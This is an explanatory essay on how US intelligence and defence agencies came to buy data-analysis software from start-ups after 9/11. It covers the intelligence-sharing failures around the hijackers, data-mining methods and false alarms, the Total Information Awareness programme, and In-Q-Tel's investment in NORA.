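# How US security agencies came to buy data analysis from start-ups after 9/11, from Hadoop companies to Palantir and the defence technology market

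## What the agencies lacked in 2001 and how they bought software

Since the 11 September 2001 attacks, US intelligence, military and law-enforcement agencies have bought more and more of their data-analysis software from commercial companies, many of them venture-backed start-ups. Before that, they had mostly paid large contractors to build such systems to order. The best known of the newer suppliers is Palantir, which was founded in 2003 and sells software that joins and searches an organisation's separate databases. Makers of drones and large language models later entered the same market. Their largest customer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

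Before the attacks, the agencies had failed to put together information they already held, which is partly why start-ups were later able to sell to them. But the way the agencies bought software suited large contractors and kept most young companies out.

### What the government knew about two of the hijackers

The 9/11 Commission (2004), the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks, gives the fullest official account. It found that agencies held relevant information but did not share or pool it. Its most detailed example concerns Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two al-Qaeda members who helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

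In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was studying messages associated with three men it knew only as Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Its database held enough to suggest Nawaf's full name, Nawaf al-Hazmi, and to show that he was an old friend of Khalid, whose full name was Khalid al-Mihdhar. The State Department had a record of the US visa it had given Hazmi in Jeddah, on almost the same day as Mihdhar's. But the NSA saw its job as answering requests from agencies such as the CIA, and none asked about these men. In January 2000 the CIA watched Mihdhar at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a US visa. It did not put him on the watchlist of suspected terrorists or tell the FBI. The CIA lost track of the men in Bangkok, and on 15 January Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles.

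The 9/11 Commission counted four more chances in 2001. In January an informant identified Khallad, a planner of the bombing of the warship USS Cole, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. This linked Mihdhar to Khallad, but the FBI agents on the Cole case did not learn of it. In May a CIA official reread the old cables, which mentioned Mihdhar's visa, but did not ask whether either man was in the United States. On 11 June analysts from both agencies showed the Cole agents pictures of Mihdhar. The FBI analyst thought the rules barred her from sharing what the NSA had reported about him, and the CIA analyst knew about the visa but did not volunteer it. Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and flew into New York on 4 July.

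On 21 August an FBI analyst finally found the cable reporting Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and understood its significance. Hazmi and Mihdhar went onto the watchlist on 24 August. The FBI's New York office received the request to search for Mihdhar marked "routine", which allowed 30 days. It assigned the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he asked the Los Angeles office for help on 11 September.

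Some of this came from "the wall", the FBI's name for a set of 1995 procedures on passing intelligence to criminal prosecutors. According to the 9/11 Commission, agents misread the procedures almost at once and came to believe that they could not give criminal investigators any intelligence. The bureau's computers made the problem worse. The commission's staff reported that field agents usually did not know what colleagues in their own office were investigating.

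The 9/11 Commission put most of the blame on the "need to know" principle, under which an official must show a need for a record before seeing it. This principle works only if someone can tell in advance who will need which records. The Commission proposed that agencies keep their own databases but let users at other agencies search them, with access rules and a log of every query. It thought the technology for this already existed but that agencies lacked rules for using it.

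Not everyone accepted that. Popp (2004), in *Countering Terrorism Through Information Technology*, drew on an earlier congressional inquiry to argue that 11 September might have been an ordinary day had analysts had better tools for connecting the records in their databases. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, took the other side: the agencies needed sharper focus and ordinary detective work, and perhaps a quicker way to gather what they held on a named suspect. (Jonas had a stake in that last item. He had founded a company that sold software for matching identities.)

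The Mihdhar case partly supports both sides. A search across the NSA's and the State Department's files would have turned up Hazmi's full name and visa in early 2000. But when the FBI analyst searched a shared intelligence database in June 2001, she found nothing about visas or travel to the United States. The CIA had never circulated its reports on Mihdhar, so no search tool could have found them there. It is also unclear how much a successful search would have helped. The 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting alone would have prevented the attacks, since al-Qaeda adapted when some of its men failed to get into the country. It thought that detaining Hazmi and Mihdhar in August 2001 could have derailed the plot, though finding them in time would have taken luck.

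The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required agencies to share information better, and the FBI had its own modernisation programme, Trilogy. The Center for Public Integrity reported that seven years after the attacks, FBI agents still largely could not share investigative files electronically.

### Link analysis, pattern-based data mining and entity resolution

Three methods recur in the software that agencies went on to buy, and public argument has often run them together.

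Link analysis starts from a known person, number or address and follows its recorded connections to others. Jonas and Harper point out that Hazmi and Salem al-Hazmi booked their flights with the same New Jersey address and the same Visa card. Another hijacker, Ahmed al-Nami, applied for a Florida identity card with an address that Hazmi and Saeed al-Ghamdi had also used. These records connect Hazmi to three other hijackers, two of them on a different aircraft. Even a private investigator could have begun the search through a data broker, a company that collects personal records and sells access to them, because Hazmi had a driving licence, a registered car and an entry in the San Diego telephone directory. The method looks more effective in hindsight, because shared addresses also lead to innocent flatmates and landlords, and an analyst working before an attack has to decide which links to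 drop.

Pattern-based data mining searches large data sets for statistical patterns that may mark out people nobody has yet noticed, rather than starting from a suspect. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security*, written for members of Congress in 2008, illustrates the difference with a hardware shop. A manager who guesses that people who buy hammers also buy nails can check the guess against the sales records. A data-mining program can work without a guess, comparing tool purchases with customers' age, occupation, car and distance from the shop all at once. It picks out the combinations that stand out but cannot determine whether they mean anything.

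A shop can learn patterns from thousands of past sales, but terrorist attacks are few and unlike one another. This is the main reason Jonas and Harper thought the method unfit for finding terrorists. The method also flags the wrong people, which became an issue in Total Information Awareness, the Pentagon's first large project of this kind. Analysts can also write the pattern themselves. The Department of Justice describes pattern-based queries as searches for data that match, or depart from, a pattern set beforehand.

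US law uses this distinction in a 2007 act, now U.S. Code *§ 2000ee–3*, which requires agencies to report their data mining to Congress but defines data mining as only pattern-based searches for signs of terrorism or crime. Under the act, agencies don't have to report searches that start with a particular person's identifiers, or searches whose sole purpose is to detect fraud against the government. EPIC (2025), a privacy campaign group, argues that this division is too blunt to keep up with analysis that uses AI, and that agencies treat the reports as optional.

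Entity resolution means deciding whether records in different databases refer to the same person or thing. It can go wrong by missing a real match or by making a false one. In spring 2001 the CIA was collecting reports about an al-Qaeda figure it knew only as "Mukhtar". On 28 August a cable said that Mukhtar was a nickname of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who turned out to be the plot's organiser, but according to the 9/11 Commission nobody matched it with the earlier reports. A false match had nearly occurred in December 2000, when CIA officers wondered whether Khallad and Khalid al-Mihdhar were one man, until the informant looked at the photographs and established that they were two.

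Software does this in stages, which *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes. The program first breaks each record into standard fields, such as name, street and year of birth. Large files have too many pairs of records to compare them all, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. A million records make about 500 billion pairs. The program therefore sorts records into blocks, for instance by sex and year of birth, and compares only those within a block. It scores how closely the fields agree, allowing for variant spellings, and merges the matches into a single record. Each stage can go wrong. If a clerk mistypes a year of birth, the record lands in the wrong block and the program never compares it with its match. Mistakes also carry over into link analysis, where a wrongly merged record gives one person another's connections.

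### How agencies usually bought software

An agency that wanted software for any of this had to buy it under rules that also governed ships and aircraft. Officials wrote a requirement listing what the system must do, then found money in the budget, invited bids and chose a winner. At a U.S. House of Representatives (2016) hearing, the committee's chairman said that requirements, budgeting and contracting could each take two years or more before a major programme began. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), timed 129 contracts related to weapon systems and found that the wait from invitation to award ranged from under a month to over four years, with no visible relation to the contract's value.

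A system that got through this process could become a programme of record, a military programme with its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan. Suppliers want that line most of all because it brings them money year after year.

Government contracts come in two main kinds. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the supplier's allowable costs plus a fee, so the taxpayer bears most of the risk of an overrun, and the supplier has to keep accounts that government auditors accept. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier delivers for an agreed sum and bears any overrun. Cost-plus suits things that do not exist yet. A company with a finished product generally prefers a fixed price because it can keep what it saves. Agencies are supposed to hold a competition for both kinds of contract. The law allows them to choose a supplier without competition, known as a sole-source award,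 only on stated grounds such as urgency or the lack of any other capable supplier.

In 1994 Congress told agencies to buy existing commercial products, where practicable, before paying to develop new ones. Palantir later sued the Army over this preference.

Large contractors did well under this system. Ten suppliers accounted for more than a third of the Pentagon's purchases in fiscal year 2011, according to RAND, a research institute that often works for the department. In the opinion piece *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) trace this concentration to decades of outsourcing, followed by mergers when defence budgets fell after the Cold War. They argue that the government gave up its own capacity to build and maintain technology and did not get the cheaper innovation it had hoped for. Congress has repeatedly tried to reform defence purchasing since the 1970s, according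 to the Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Reform in the FY2016-FY2018 National Defense Authorization Acts* (2018). The report also lists intelligence analysis among the services that the Pentagon buys from contractors.

The growth of intelligence contracting after 2001 is hard to measure precisely. When the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004, even the total intelligence budget was secret. The panel spoke only of "tens of billions of dollars" and urged the government to publish the sums. There is therefore no official public baseline for measuring the contractors' share. Figures for the Pentagon as a whole are better, though they cover far more than intelligence. Schwartz and Peters (2019), in *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, put its yearly obligations at more than $300 billion. An obligation is money the government has legally committed to pay. It differs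 from a contract's ceiling, the most an agency may order, which companies often quote in press releases.

The "other transaction", a binding agreement outside most procurement law, is the one part of the market with a clear record of growth. Officials can negotiate its terms much as a private buyer would, but Carpenter and Neenan (2024) note in *Defense Primer* that rules meant to protect transparency, accountability and competition no longer apply. Congress made the Pentagon's authority to use such agreements for prototypes permanent in 2015. Obligations for prototypes and the production that follows them rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO. For most of the period after the attacks, the Pentagon spent very little this way, and as late as 2017 prototype agreements made up less than 1 per cent of its contract obligations.

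### Firms that could not sell and firms that would not

A start-up's first obstacle was often getting a security clearance. Staff need one to see classified data, and the company needs one to hold it. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, normally because the sponsor has classified work for it to do. But a newcomer often needs a clearance to win such work in the first place. The CIA's venture fund, In-Q-Tel, was one way round this problem.

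The long wait for contracts was also a problem for start-ups. A large contractor can wait four years for an award because its other contracts cover its payroll, but a start-up that raises enough money for only a year or two at a time may go bankrupt before bidding closes.

Even a successful trial could fail to win lasting funding. An office with some research money can pay for a pilot fairly quickly, but a programme of record needs a place in a budget that the Pentagon starts to draft about two years ahead, and somebody has to give up money for it. People in the business call the gap between the two the "valley of death". In a 2018 presentation, GAO listed the obstacles to lasting funding for prototypes: long budget timeframes, competing priorities, a risk-averse culture and the difficulty of fitting a prototype into an existing programme's schedule.

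These obstacles stopped companies that wanted to sell, but other companies could have sold and chose not to. GAO's *Military Acquisitions* (2017) asked 12 innovative companies that did not usually work with the Pentagon what put them off. They named the complexity of the process, long contracting timelines, unstable budgets, inexperienced contracting staff, contract terms peculiar to government, and worries over intellectual property. The sample is small and the firms had an interest in easier terms, but their answers include different kinds of problem. A slow process can make it impossible for a small firm to sell, while a firm worried about its intellectual property can usually sell but has decided that the contract is not worth the risk to a product it also sells to other customers. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the mid-2010s, a speaker said that Congress had changed the law so that companies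 need not give up what they had developed at their own expense.

Some companies refuse defence work because they object to how their technology will be used. Google had the contract, money and engineers to work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI, but gave up the work in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Faster awards and looser agreements can bring in companies that could not otherwise sell to the government, and better terms may win over those worried about protecting their code, but these changes do not resolve objections to the use itself.

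## Total Information Awareness and the data brokers

The Pentagon's first large attempt to fix the failures of 2001 was its own research programme. In January 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays universities and companies to develop new military technology, opened an Information Awareness Office. Its head was John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair. The office's main project, Total Information Awareness (TIA), was supposed to combine tools for searching, translating and analysing data into one prototype that intelligence agencies could test.

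A senior Pentagon official put the cost of Total Information Awareness at $10 million for fiscal year 2003, while EPIC, a critic of the programme, counted $112 million. *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report from March 2003, explained the gap. DARPA had set aside $10 million to join the parts together, but it had asked for $137.5 million for all sixteen projects in Poindexter's office. Some of these predated the attacks, and only $53 million was for data mining and related analysis.

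### The search that DARPA proposed

DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes the program's parts. Genisys would let an analyst query many databases at once without knowing which of them held the answer or how each was organised. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery would extract names and relationships from text, such as intelligence messages and news reports, and look for suspicious patterns among them. Other projects covered machine translation, software to help analysts at different agencies work together, and sensors that could recognise people at a distance.

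The search would begin with a "red team" of experts, who would imagine an attack and work out what the attackers had to do beforehand. The attackers might buy air tickets to scout a target, pay for special training or buy materials for a bomb. Together, the records of these transactions would form a pattern. Analysts would search for that pattern in whatever databases they could legally use, follow the links from any matches and write up competing explanations of what they had found. Other analysts and officials would then estimate which attacks might follow and how to prevent them.

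DARPA insisted that Total Information Awareness would look for predicted patterns, not merely unusual ones. But it also wanted software that could learn patterns by itself. Jonas and Harper found the programme's documents unclear on whether it would use data mining as they defined it.

One of the programme's targets was a set of patterns covering at least 90 per cent of known foreign terrorist attacks. The target took no account of how many innocent people fit the same patterns, so a search could meet it and still be useless. In May 2003 DARPA had only just begun to test for false alarms and had no results to report. Nine agencies and military commands, including the CIA and the NSA, had joined a trial network, where analysts used the tools on material such as data from detainees from Afghanistan. DARPA called the first experiments very impressive but kept the details classified, so the best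 public evidence of promise it could offer was that nine organisations had wanted to take part.

DARPA also planned privacy controls. An audit trail would record who had used the system and how. Under what DARPA called selective revelation, software would hide people's identities until an analyst had lawful grounds to see them, and the analyst would need further permission to see more. These controls were still being researched in 2003. DARPA expected the first privacy algorithms later that year and automatic detection of violations only in 2006.

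DARPA said it used only invented data and lawfully obtained foreign intelligence in its tests. That protected the public but made the programme hard to evaluate. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, pointed out in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that only real data can show whether a method works in practice, and that almost all the people in real databases have no connection with terrorism.

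### How Congress ended the programme

In February 2003 Congress passed a measure by Senator Ron Wyden that would cut off funding unless the administration explained the programme within 90 days. The measure also barred the Pentagon from deploying the tools or giving them to another agency without Congress's specific approval, except for military operations abroad and foreign intelligence on non-Americans. The next month, according to the Congressional Research Service, a Pentagon official testified that the armed forces did not expect to use the system and would hand it to civilian law enforcement. He meant this as a safeguard, since courts and Congress would oversee its use, but it also suggested that the tools would be used to search Americans' records.

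In May DARPA delivered its explanation and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, conceding that the old name had made some people think it was compiling dossiers on US citizens. The new name did not help much. The Washington Times (2003) began its story with "Supersnoop technology". The American Civil Liberties Union's press release *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003) called both the programme and the government's way of selling it Orwellian. Later that year Congress withdrew the funding over privacy concerns.

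Some of the research seems to have survived. Jonas and Harper cite a February 2006 National Journal article reporting that work on using government databases and personal records to predict attacks had moved to a group linked to the NSA. The NSA's budget is secret, so the public could no longer see what the work cost or whether DARPA's planned privacy controls had moved with it.

### Records bought from companies

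DARPA said that TIA never searched commercial records about Americans, but other programmes did or planned to. MATRIX, the Multistate Anti-terrorism Information Exchange, let police forces search records from several states at once, using technology from Seisint, a data broker in Florida. Its databases held criminal histories, driving licences, vehicle registrations, prison records and photographs, according to GAO's *Data Mining* (2004), and five states were using it that spring. Officials could already look up most of these records one at a time. When the records were on paper in scattered courthouses and offices, the effort of finding them gave people some privacy, which MATRIX removed.

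The Transportation Security Administration wanted to check air passengers in a similar way. Under its planned screening system, CAPPS II, airlines would have passed on each passenger's name, address, telephone number and date of birth. Data brokers would have checked whether these details belonged to a real person, and the government would then have given the passenger a risk score. The government dropped the plan in 2004 after objections over privacy. The National Research Council noted that critics of such screening often feared the government would later use it against people behind on taxes or child support.

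Federal agencies also bought reports on named people, as did employers, landlords and private investigators. ChoicePoint and LexisNexis compiled the reports from telephone listings, car registrations, voter rolls, property records, convictions and identifying details from credit files. The National Research Council found that US privacy law mostly restricted what the government could collect, so once a company had gathered a record, investigators could often get it with few conditions. According to eWeek's *GAO Report Reveals Rampant Federal Data Mining*, civil rights advocates complained that buying data let agencies dodge the privacy laws that applied when they collected it themselves.

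GAO surveyed 128 federal departments and agencies in 2003 and 2004 about their use of data mining. Of these, 52 reported a total of 199 data-mining efforts, with 131 running and 68 planned. Of the 199 efforts, 122 involved personal information. Fifty-four involved private-sector data, such as credit reports and card transactions, and 36 of those 54 involved personal information.

These totals are a poor measure of the hunt for terrorists, because GAO used a broad definition of data mining. The most common purpose was improving services or performance, and one Navy system calculated how often ships' parts failed. Agencies listed analyzing intelligence and detecting terrorists as the purpose of only 14 efforts. That number is almost certainly too low, because DARPA reported no data mining and the CIA, the NSA and the Army did not respond, though an Army intelligence command had hosted the main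 test site for TIA.

Some of the software was already commercial. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, used the search product Verity K2 Enterprise to look for foreign terrorists and Americans connected with them. GAO's *Data Mining* (2005) examined five efforts more closely and found that agencies had taken important steps to protect privacy but still had significant problems complying with the rules.

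### The problem of false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 people among 300 million are plotting an attack, and that a test is right 99 per cent of the time for plotters and non-plotters alike. It flags 990 plotters, but also 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 3 million people. Investigators therefore have to look into some 3,000 people for each plotter they find. Because plotters are so rare, even a test that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would produce about 300 false alarms for every true one.

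The Congressional Research Service worked through a similar example for TIA, with 5,000 terrorists in a database of a million. It assumed that the system would flag 30 per cent of the terrorists and 30 per cent of everyone else, and concluded that investigators would have to check 200 suspects to find one terrorist. Such a system would be no better than drawing names at random, so the example doesn't show what even a moderately good one could do.

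Harper and Jonas, whose identity-matching company In-Q-Tel had backed, objected that predictive data mining had too few past attacks to learn from and would produce too many false alarms. Companies that use data mining to target advertisements are also wrong more than 90 per cent of the time, but each mistake costs them perhaps a dollar. A mistaken terrorism lead takes investigators away from real ones and may put an innocent person under surveillance. Harper and Jonas also rejected treating any unusual behaviour as suspicious, since everyone is unusual in some way and terrorists could take care to act normally.

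Kim Taipale, the head of a technology policy centre, answered them in Senate testimony a month later. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, argued that a sensible system would start with a higher-risk group and screen in stages, collecting more data only on those who remained. It would not apply one test to the whole population and treat everyone it flagged as a suspect.

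Testing in stages can greatly reduce false alarms. In the example above, suppose a second test, also right 99 per cent of the time, checks everyone the first one flagged. About 980 plotters and 30,000 innocent people remain. After a third test there are 970 plotters and only 300 innocent people, so roughly three alarms in four are correct. But this works only if the tests make unrelated mistakes. If all three rely on the same wrongly merged record, they may all flag the same innocent person. Taipale cited promising research on model systems but accepted that nobody yet knew whether real ones could reduce the drawbacks to an acceptable level.

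Taipale also suggested how analysts could work with so few past attacks. Plotters have to do things that are much more common than attacks, such as moving money, stealing identities or setting up front businesses. Analysts can build a separate model of each activity and combine the weak signals the models produce. They can also start from known suspects. A frequent-flyer number shared by two people may mean nothing, but it matters if one of them is a suspected terrorist, and a computer can check every shared account for such a connection.

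This last method is similar to the link analysis that Jonas and Harper recommended, so the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Taipale quoted a blog post in which Jonas called data mining useful for deciding which of many people with expired visas to investigate first.

Both sides could see support for their view in a list made by Hank Asher, the owner of Seisint. Soon after 11 September, Asher searched the company's data for people with characteristics that he thought might suggest links to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. According to Jonas and Harper, who cite a book by the reporter Robert O'Harrow, the search produced 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99 per cent of the list was wrong. Yet five hijackers in 1,200 names is about 66,000 times the rate in the population as a whole, and Taipale argued that any appreciable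 improvement of this kind helps agencies decide where to look. But Asher made the list after the attacks, when the hijackers and their methods were known, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have made such a list beforehand.

The National Research Council agreed with Jonas and Harper about the most ambitious version of the idea, concluding in 2008 that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor a desirable goal for research. But it thought searches for patterns known from past attacks, or worked out by analysts, could help people decide where to send investigators, as long as no agency arrested anyone or denied anyone their rights because of a match alone. It also found little evidence that agencies had properly evaluated their programmes. Harper (2007) told the Senate that secrecy made it hard to tell even which programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

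### What suppliers learned

DARPA's ideas for privacy controls outlasted TIA. In 2007 Taipale was still recommending selective revelation and tamper-proof audit logs, and companies found that such features helped sales. Palantir, whose founders reportedly met Poindexter early on, made access controls and audit logs part of its pitch. These controls appealed to agencies more as a way to protect their sources than to protect the public's privacy. Agencies often refuse to share data for fear of exposing sources, and the National Research Council noted that strong access controls can reassure them. Suppliers could therefore sell the same feature both as a protection for citizens and as a remedy for the failures to share intelligence before 9/11. The Council also warned that having such controls does not ensure that anyone uses them.

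Agencies were already buying commercial software and records before TIA ended, so it is harder to show that its end pushed analysis into private products. But buying them carried less political risk than running TIA, which had its own name and budget and was therefore easy for Congress to identify and defund. An agency could pay for a software licence or a ChoicePoint subscription out of its ordinary budget, and the restrictions Congress had written for TIA did not apply.

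## In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund

Before the attacks, the CIA had already begun looking for a new way to buy commercial software. In 1999 it asked a group of business people to set up In-Q-Tel, a non-profit company that uses CIA money to invest in start-ups whose products intelligence agencies might use.

Yannuzzi (2000), in *In-Q-Tel*, explains why the CIA set up the fund, from the point of view of the team that planned it. During the Cold War the agency had paid for breakthroughs such as the U-2 spy plane, but by the 1990s companies were leading in information technology. Unlike the CIA, they could offer engineers shares that might make them rich. Many people in Silicon Valley knew little about what the agency needed, although the agency and the companies there now wanted much the same technology, such as data mining, machine translation and secure networks.

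The fullest account of In-Q-Tel's early years is Business Executives for National Security's *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), a review by 30 business people that Congress had ordered. Before it became an investor, In-Q-Tel hired a contractor to combine products already on sale, with disappointing results. Then it invited bids for set requirements, and SAIC, a large government contractor of the kind it was supposed to look beyond, won two of them. In September 1999 it hired Gilman Louie as chief executive. Louie had created a popular flight simulator and imported the game Tetris, according to Government Executive's *Raising The Ante* (2002). Newspapers called the company the CIA's venture capital firm, and more than 250 small companies promptly sent in ideas.

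In-Q-Tel is closer to the investment arms that large companies keep to get early access to useful technology than to a venture capital firm, which invests mainly to make money. The label "venture fund" is therefore slightly misleading. Smith (2014), a lawyer at the firm that advised on In-Q-Tel's creation, named the investment arms of Intel, Motorola and Disney as models.

### From a problem to a purchase

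The CIA funds In-Q-Tel through a five-year charter and a contract that the two renew each year. A 1949 law lets the CIA spend money outside the usual procurement rules, so In-Q-Tel can offer start-ups ordinary commercial terms, without most of the government's clauses on accounting and intellectual property. At first, In-Q-Tel did only unclassified work, so a start-up could adapt its product for the CIA before anyone on its staff had a security clearance.

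According to Business Executives for National Security, an In-Q-Tel deal begins with a list of the CIA's problems. The In-Q-Tel Interface Center, a CIA office of 13 people, drew up the first list in 1999. It interviewed about 100 specialists, collected some 500 suggestions and cut them to between 30 and 40, dropping or rewording those that would reveal secrets. The final list included searching the internet without being noticed and finding relationships in data automatically.

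In-Q-Tel then looks for companies that might have an answer, and examines their technology and finances. In 2001 its board had to approve any investment above $250,000, while the CIA could comment but had no veto.

In-Q-Tel normally pays a company for a specific piece of work, usually adapting its product to the CIA's problem, and often takes a small stake as well. It is not allowed to buy shares without also ordering work. Most of the money goes on the work. Up to March 2001, In-Q-Tel had spent about $30 million on projects and pilots and $2.6 million on shares. It was still combining the two in 2011, when Digital Reasoning, which makes software for analysing text, announced a single agreement covering investment, licensing and development, according to In-Q-Tel's *Digital Reasoning Systems Secures IQT Investment to Advance Analytics* (2011).

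Next, the company builds a prototype and tests it on unclassified material that resembles the CIA's. If it works, the CIA runs a pilot inside the agency, first with In-Q-Tel's help and then with the officers who would use the product. In-Q-Tel can also end a project early, as it did with one disappointing project, saving two-thirds of the contract's value.

The CIA decides whether to buy a product only after the pilot, under its own purchasing rules. It holds a competition if other products could do the job, or makes a sole-source award if none could. The office that wants the product usually hasn't budgeted for it, because it didn't know the product existed, so the Interface Center keeps a fund to pay for introducing it. The fund partly solves the problem of the "valley of death", the gap between a pilot and lasting funding.

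The panel thought this last stage was the weakest. Software for the CIA's classified network had to pass up to six review boards and 136 steps. Analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the press than from their own agency. Some offices resented it as a "tax" because the CIA had taken money from their budgets to start it. The panel supported In-Q-Tel but was not convinced that the CIA could take in new technology quickly. Yannuzzi had already warned that even if the venture did well commercially, it would be a failure if CIA managers did not use its products.

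The attacks of 11 September came five weeks after Congress released the panel's report. Until then, Louie had argued with CIA officials over how much new technology mattered, but after the attacks he said, "Speed is everything now", in an article that Information Security News reposted. Hundreds of technology companies approached In-Q-Tel, according to the Associated Press's *They find anything they want*.

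### How NORA found hidden relationships

In-Q-Tel's portfolio already included Systems Research and Development (SRD), a Las Vegas company founded by Jeff Jonas, who later criticised predictive data mining. Jonas built its main product, Non-Obvious Relationship Awareness (NORA), for casinos. A casino can lose a lot of money if a dealer is secretly working with a player, and the evidence may be spread across its staff files, hotel bookings and list of banned cheats. NORA searched these records together, using entity resolution and then link analysis.

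Suppose a casino has these three invented records:

| Record | Where it comes from | Name | Date of birth | Address | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff file (dealer) | Daniel Reyes | 4 March 1970 | 18 Palm Court | 555-0142 |
| 2 | List of banned players | Robert Hale | 9 June 1968 | 77 Mesa Road | 555-0199 |
| 3 | Loyalty club | Bob Hale | 9 June 1968 | 18 Palm Court | 555-0199 |

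Records 2 and 3 have the same date of birth and telephone number, and Bob is short for Robert. The software therefore treats them as one man, who has joined the loyalty club despite being banned. Record 1 has the same address as record 3, but the name, date of birth and telephone number are different. The software keeps Reyes as a separate person and links him to Hale.

Records 1 and 2 have nothing in common, so comparing the staff file with the list of banned players would not have connected the two men. The link appears only after the software merges records 2 and 3.

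The casino could set NORA to send an alert whenever it found a link between an employee and a banned player. Alerts went out by email, pager or mobile phone within seconds, according to an SRD announcement published by In-Q-Tel (2002). Staff then decided whether to investigate.

The link may be innocent, as Hale might have moved into 18 Palm Court after Reyes left. In The Cyberlaw Podcast's *If I save Earth, you're gonna owe me*, Jonas recalls sitting on a flight next to a man who had lived in the same flat as Mohamed Atta, one of the 9/11 hijackers, but at a different time. Jonas thought the address would cause the man trouble for years, because many systems don't handle dates carefully enough.

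Longer chains are even less reliable. Baseline's *NORA and ANNA* says the software could follow connections across more than 30 degrees of separation, but a chain that long could probably link almost any two people in the country. It helps if an analyst can check the records behind a match. IBM, which later owned the software, advertised that it kept every source record, while most systems kept only the newest or best version of a person's details.

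Jonas also developed a way for organisations to compare records without showing them to each other. Each organisation runs its names, dates of birth and licence numbers through the same formula, which turns them into codes that are hard to reverse. Identical entries produce the same code, so a computer can find matches by comparing codes. But changing a single letter produces a completely different code, so variant spellings have to be standardised first. Jonas accepted that attackers have ways of breaking such schemes, and said only that the codes were safer than readable text.

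### What In-Q-Tel's money did for SRD

In-Q-Tel first funded SRD in 2001. The July 2002 announcement reported a further investment but gave no sum. In it, Louie said the software had tremendous value for companies protecting their assets and for government. IBM bought SRD in January 2005 for an undisclosed price. In its press release, *IBM Acquires SRD, Breaks New Ground in Identity Resolution Software* (2005), IBM offered the software to banks, insurers and healthcare companies as well as governments. Without the sum invested or the sale price, outsiders cannot work out what In-Q-Tel made on the deal.

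The benefit to the CIA is even harder to establish. One of the three pilots the panel counted in 2001 used link analysis to compare personnel records. The panel did not name the supplier, but the software may have been NORA, since the panel interviewed Jonas. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, later said the agency had adapted the technology that Las Vegas used to catch corrupt card players and applied it to terrorists. His account is good evidence that the CIA used the software, but not that it helped the agency find anyone it would otherwise have missed.

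SRD is also a poor example of In-Q-Tel discovering an unknown company, because the government already knew about its software. According to Newswise's *Vegas 911*, the NSA had invited Jonas to speak at a conference in 1998, three years before In-Q-Tel invested. In-Q-Tel could add money and a way into the CIA.

### Budgets, investments and products in use

The CIA's contracts with In-Q-Tel came to $28.7 million in fiscal year 1999, $37.3 million in 2000 and $33 million in 2001. By mid-2001 In-Q-Tel had looked at more than 750 business plans and signed contracts with 23 companies. By 2006 it had invested about $150 million in more than 90 companies and had agreements with other agencies, including the FBI. By 2016 it listed 325 investments, including Palantir and several database companies, such as Cloudera, 10gen and Cloudant. It later backed Databricks. Its revenue in 2024 was about $108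 million.

Google Earth is the best-known product to come out of In-Q-Tel's portfolio. In 2003 the fund invested in Keyhole, whose software displayed maps and satellite images. Google bought Keyhole the following year and built Google Earth on its technology.

In-Q-Tel's supporters often cite the private money invested alongside its own. The 2001 panel calculated that each dollar In-Q-Tel spent on shares and development had "leveraged" $2.15 from others. Deborah Lee James, an executive of the organisation that ran the review, said that a dollar invested produced $2.15 in value, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). But the figure measures other investors' spending, and nobody knows how useful that spending was to the CIA. It also doesn't show that In-Q-Tel attracted the money. Some of it would have been invested anyway, because the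 panel noted that In-Q-Tel was more likely to invest where venture capital firms already had.

There is no good public figure for how many products the agencies went on to use. The panel found five available for use or demonstration in 2001, besides the three pilots. One user told the panel that a pilot did in minutes what technicians had said would take two or three days. By 2005 In-Q-Tel had reportedly delivered more than 100 technologies to the CIA, but that total doesn't distinguish software that analysts used every day from software they tried once and dropped.

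### Conflicts of interest and secrecy

In-Q-Tel's directors, whom it calls trustees, often come from the industry it invests in. In 2016 a Wall Street Journal investigation found that nearly half had a financial connection with a company that In-Q-Tel had funded. Fortune's *Venture capitalism for spy games* (2013) reported that In-Q-Tel usually invested alongside venture capital firms, including Greylock and Kleiner Perkins, whose partners sat on its board. One of these partners, Howard Cox of Greylock, served on the panel that reviewed In-Q-Tel in 2001 and was on In-Q-Tel's board by 2006.

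In-Q-Tel had early rules against such conflicts. A policy of March 2000 required staff and trustees to get the board's approval before investing their own money in a company In-Q-Tel backed. That policy did not cover the much larger sums a trustee's venture firm might invest, though In-Q-Tel also had a general conflict-of-interest policy. Its defenders can reasonably argue that a board without working investors would be worse at judging start-ups, and point out that half of the original ten trustees declined pay.

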